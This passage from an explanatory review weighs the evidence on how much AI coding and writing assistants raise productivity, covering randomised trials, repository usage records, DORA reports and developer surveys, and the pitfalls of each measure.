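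Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Noy and Zhang also paid people for good work. The tasks differed in more basic ways. A professional who needs a competent business document may be content with the first good draft, while someone writing an original story has a reason to keep changing it. Jo and Raghavan also gave people the assistant only after they had finished brainstorming, so it couldn't save them time finding an idea. The two results are therefore better read as findings about different kinds of writing than as evidence that assistants have become less useful.

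A much larger experiment tests feedback on drafts instead of help with writing. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), researchers randomised 34,340 scientific manuscripts within 150 fields and sent AI-generated comments to authors while the papers were still being developed. They follow what happens to the papers and whether the authors take up AI writing tools within a year. The design suits long documents, which few people would agree to write while being timed, but it measures the effect of offering feedback and can't show how much time a writing assistant saves.

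### The best current estimates

No later trial has replaced METR's figures for experienced open-source developers. The newest productivity study in METR's *Featured Research* is a survey. METR has considered shorter and better-paid trials, in which more people might agree to work without AI, and trials with fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. Fixed tasks would make the timing fairer but would bring back an old complaint about the Copilot trial, that a task someone else wrote may be nothing like people's actual work.

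For these developers, TFD's combined time saving of 6% is a reasonable estimate for tasks they were willing to do with or without AI, using the tools of late 2025. The saving across all their work was probably larger. The 19% slowdown is out of date as a description of current assistants, and METR's belief that developers are now faster is not a measurement. The agents of late 2026 are considerably more capable than those in either METR trial, and there is no sound randomised estimate of how much time they save an expert working on familiar code.

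The three-firm experiment is still the broadest randomised evidence for developers in large companies. Its 26% increase in pull requests would mean about a fifth less time per task if working hours and the size of a pull request stayed the same. The experiment tested an early form of Copilot, not agents that can work unattended. On a well-defined task, less experienced developers can expect more help than experts, but the evidence doesn't establish that inexperience is the reason. The Copilot and METR trials differed in their tasks, tools and participants, and neither randomly assigned people to familiar or unfamiliar code.

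Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 indicators of productivity in research on coding assistants, but a typical study used only five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support one simple answer for all contexts. A company could run a small trial on its own work, but it would need to record every task that staff decline to submit. If staff mostly hold back the tasks they would least like to do without AI, the trial will underestimate the saving.

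## Usage records and surveys

Companies that can't run a trial still have a record of almost everything their developers submit. GitHub and similar services log each change, who reviewed it and when it was merged into the main code, and the makers of coding assistants log who uses them and how much. These records can cover thousands of people over several years, including the kinds of task that developers kept out of METR's trial. But they measure activity rather than useful work, and developers aren't randomly assigned to use AI.

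### What the records count

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The work will appear in several records, each of which can change for reasons unrelated to how useful the codes are.

| Record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | Rises if the assistant writes 200 lines where 50 would do |
| Merged pull requests | Rises if developers split one change into three |
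| Reverts, which undo an earlier change | Miss faults that someone repairs with a new change, or that nobody has found |
| Review time | Falls if reviewers stop reading the code |
| Releases, the versions offered to users | Stay the same if a project publishes monthly, however much each version contains |
| Downloads | Depend on whether people hear about the program |

Researchers also have to work out who used AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, identified Claude Code users by searching public projects for a settings file that the product reads. This method misses people who used the product only on private code. When the researchers compared their method with GitHub's internal data for November 2025, public activity revealed only 24% of the people using GitHub's own autonomous agent.

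### Comparisons without random assignment

Because early adopters are often already more productive, researchers compare each developer with her own earlier work and subtract the change among people who had not adopted AI. Suppose a developer submits 20 pull requests a month before she starts using an assistant and 30 afterwards, while her colleagues without one go from 20 to 24 over the same months. Using this method, called difference-in-differences, researchers subtract the colleagues' increase of 4 from her increase of 10 and attribute the remaining 6 pull requests to the assistant.

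The calculation assumes that without AI she would have gained the same 4 as her colleagues. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before she adopted it, but they can't rule out another change at the same time. If she started using the assistant because her manager had just given her a large new project, the estimated effect of AI will include pull requests that the project would have produced anyway.

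The colleagues may also be using AI without the researchers knowing, which would hide part of its effect. Demirer et al. avoided this by comparing each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They also repeated the analysis with two products that don't use AI, to see how much of the apparent gain came from people adopting tools when they were busy. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but activity rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Docker may make developers more productive, but even if the whole 23% came from busy people adopting it, that would explain only a small part of the 109% rise that followed the adoption of agents that work alongside a developer.

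### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

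Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Developers present throughout the study increased their output by slightly more, so the rise didn't come from hiring faster developers.

The doubling of pull requests is well established, but AI's share of it is much less certain. After removing changes that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Starting to use AI accounted for a jump of about 12%, and most of the remaining gain came as people used it more. This estimate could be too low, because the method also removes gains from a better model that helps everybody in the same month. It could also be too high, because productive developers accumulate more AI-written code even if AI isn't what makes them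 productive. Two other methods, designed for cases where people adopt at different times, gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. They worked about one more day a month and did more work outside normal hours, but He and colleagues estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of this shows that the additional code was worth writing. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold to roughly $20, which is still small compared with an engineer's salary.

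He and colleagues call their results "an upper envelope" because conditions were unusually favourable. The company was young and enthusiastic about AI, set no limit on spending, and had many new code repositories. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI was followed by a 44% rise in pull requests. In older ones the rise was 12%, which could have been due to chance. Michels and colleagues had proposed that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code, which would explain much of the disagreement between productivity studies. The 44% rise supports their claim about new code. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger rise.

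It is also unclear why the effect grew over time. Developers may have become better at using AI, or the models may have improved. Demirer and colleagues favour the second explanation. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in activity fell and then levelled off for several months, before rising sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In another study, He and colleagues also tried to detect the effect of model releases, but their method produced an equally large effect for August 2025, when no new model had come out. Models improved and use increased at the same time in their data, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

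### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's total pull requests more than tripled, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

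The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI-written pull requests that people reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, though He and colleagues describe it as stable. If those rates apply to the start and end of the study, the number of unmerged pull requests per active developer rose from about two a month to nearly seven. Some of the newest may still have been waiting for a decision when the data ended. Even a steady merge rate would not have been strong evidence of quality, because the company had changed who checked the code, and the new reviewers may have been more lenient.

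### From writing code to using it

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to find out how much of the extra code reached users. They combined public records with Microsoft's confidential data on GitHub Copilot. The table shows how much each kind of output had increased 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each of three kinds of assistant.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Total |
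|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 31% |

The widely quoted figures of 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases come from the last column. The 180% figure adds the effect on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effects on people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody in the study went from having no AI to making 180% more commits. The total for releases includes nothing for agents working alone, because they can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

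The study averages each person's percentage change, which gives a larger number than the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they made only 11% more commits. The least active developers in the study had the largest percentage gains, so total output probably rose by much less than 180%.

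#### How the gain shrinks

Coding can speed up a lot while releases increase only a little, because writing code is only one step. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours, five to write and five to review, test and release. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the feature takes six hours, so the same people can finish 67% more features even though they write code five times as fast. Even if writing took no time, they could only double their output. A finished feature may then wait weeks for the next release, and users still have to discover it and want it.

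Demirer and colleagues express this idea as a formula. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on the output of the stage before it, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. With these values, doubling the amount of code raises the output of the next stage by 43%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 59%.

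Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the formula predicts 55% more files changed and, after four more stages, 9% more releases. The actual increases were 51% and 10%. This close fit is only limited evidence for the formula, because the researchers chose its two values to match these results. But the formula helps show how agents differ from autocomplete. Agents working alongside a developer raised files changed by 187%, far above the 59% limit, so they must be doing more than supplying extra lines of code. If later agents take over more of the reviewing and testing, the gap between code written and software released could narrow.

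The number of releases may also understate the benefit. A project that publishes monthly will have twelve releases a year, even if each now contains twice as many improvements. The researchers also had to leave out anyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adopting AI, so the 30% excludes people whom AI helped to publish for the first time.

#### New apps and their users

Counting new apps avoids part of this problem, since people can download them. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Growth was slower in Google's Play Store, where the number of new apps had been falling, and there was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

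The extra apps didn't lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and fell for Chrome extensions, as they had before agents arrived. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

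The researchers go too far in concluding that the new apps have not even helped people find programs that suit them better. When the share of apps reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rises if the number of new apps grows by more than half, and by April 2026 it had at least doubled. Some people may have found an app they preferred without using apps more overall. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the new apps are worse or just harder to find among so many others, and that a year may be too short to judge.

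#### Records of AI-assisted writing

Books provide a similar record for prose. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. The additional titles did seem to benefit readers, because many books with small audiences added up to a substantial one. But sales and reviews can't show whether an assistant improved a particular author's writing.

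The closest equivalent to a merge rate for everyday writing is the share of suggestions that people keep. Jo and Raghavan's trials showed that this share depends on the writer's goals as well as on the suggestions.

### What later happens to AI-written code

If AI-written code were much worse than human code, developers would have to undo or repair more of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reverts per developer rose, but the number of pull requests rose more, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely than usual to follow it with a bug fix rather than a new feature in the same repository.

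That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it would miss a fault that another developer found three months later. Bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests overall. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old problems or repairing faults in the new code. The company's records of reported problems could help settle this, but the researchers did not have them.

Popescu and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, studied public projects and found that agents' code had more churn, meaning later rewriting and deletion, than human code. He and colleagues also cite their own earlier work on projects that adopted Cursor, where development sped up in the short term but the code became more complex in the longer term. Similarly, *Who Finishes the Job?* found extra fixes in agents' merged pull requests, though Borg's experiment found no penalty after one round of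 changes. These results suggest that AI-written code often needs some extra work later, but none of them shows how much that work costs a company over several years.

### DORA on speed and stability

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams every year about how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes cause problems. In its 2024 results, teams that used more AI delivered software more slowly. In 2025 they delivered it faster, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), but greater use of AI was still associated with less stable software. DORA judges instability partly by the rework rate, which RedMonk describes as a measure of unplanned deployments, such as an urgent update to fix something the last one broke.

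Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see speed improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. In his summary in *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) writes that AI "improves throughput, but often at the cost of stability". A survey can't establish that AI was the cause. A team with an impossible deadline may use more AI and also release more broken software, some of which it would have released without AI.

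The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) also describes AI as an amplifier that strengthens well-run organisations and worsens the problems of struggling ones. It is based on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative research. The finding that AI use is associated with instability is a little more credible because Google, which sells AI coding tools, had little to gain from reporting it.

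DORA's findings need not conflict with the steady revert rate that He and colleagues found, because the two measure different things. If an update takes a shop's website down for an hour and an engineer repairs it with a new change, the update causes instability but is never reverted. One company may also manage the risk better than most.

### What surveys can measure

Surveys are the most direct way to find out how people feel about their tools, how they use them and what frustrates them. The answers to even a simple question about use depend on its wording and on who responds. He et al. cite a Stack Overflow survey in which, by 2025, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to. DORA found that 90% of its respondents already used AI at work, typically for two hours a day. The Stack Overflow figure is lower even though it includes developers who only planned to use AI, so the difference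 probably comes from who took part.

Atlassian surveyed more than 1,500 software practitioners for its 2026 report on developers' experience. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis* that 87% of developers said AI helped them ship work faster, but only 28% noticed less friction in their daily work than before AI. Their biggest complaint was the difficulty of finding information, followed by meetings and switching between tasks. Atlassian sells project management and document-sharing software meant to help with some of these problems, so it had a reason to ask about them. The complaints still make sense, since writing code faster doesn't reduce the time developers spend in meetings.

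#### Estimates of time saved

The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. This drop is unlikely to mean that AI became much less useful, because usage records show that output per developer was still rising over much of the same period, and newer models seemed to add to the increase.

Several other things could explain the fall. In 2025 many developers could still remember working without AI. By 2026 they may have been comparing their week with the previous year's, when they already had an assistant. They may also have started to subtract the time spent checking. In the 2026 survey, 49% said they spent at least four hours a week on tasks such as reviewing AI output and correcting prompts. A developer who saves twelve hours of typing and spends five on checking could honestly report a saving of either twelve hours or seven,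 and only the first would count towards the 25%.

A fixed threshold can also exaggerate a small change. If most people think they save between nine and eleven hours, lowering every estimate by two hours would put nearly all of them below a ten-hour threshold. Different people may also have answered the survey in each of the two years.

Developers may also have misjudged their time savings in these answers, as they misjudged their own speed in METR's first trial. Neither the 68% nor the 25% is therefore good evidence of whether AI was saving most developers ten hours a week at the time. The change does show that developers now describe the benefit more cautiously.

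People can better estimate things they can see, such as whether their team produces more code. In a survey by LocalStack, 65% of respondents said their teams generated at least twice as much code as before AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development*. Respondents also estimated that nearly 40% of AI-generated code never reaches production, the version that customers use. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much human-written code teams throw away. LocalStack sells software testing environments, and its technology chief presents testing as the new bottleneck.

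#### Using AI because it is expected

Surveys can also help explain usage records. In Atlassian's survey, 41% of developers said they sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt that others expected it. A company's logs would count that use like any other. In the same survey, 64% of leaders associated greater use of AI with better outcomes. If leaders therefore reward heavy use, developers have a reason to use AI even for tasks they could do faster themselves, and the logs will show adoption rising.

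Researchers can learn more by combining usage records with surveys. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) brings together 13,360 chat sessions between developers and AI assistants, the full history of the 1,356 open-source projects the sessions came from, and a survey of developers. Researchers can use data like these to compare what developers believe about AI with what they asked it to do and what became of the code.
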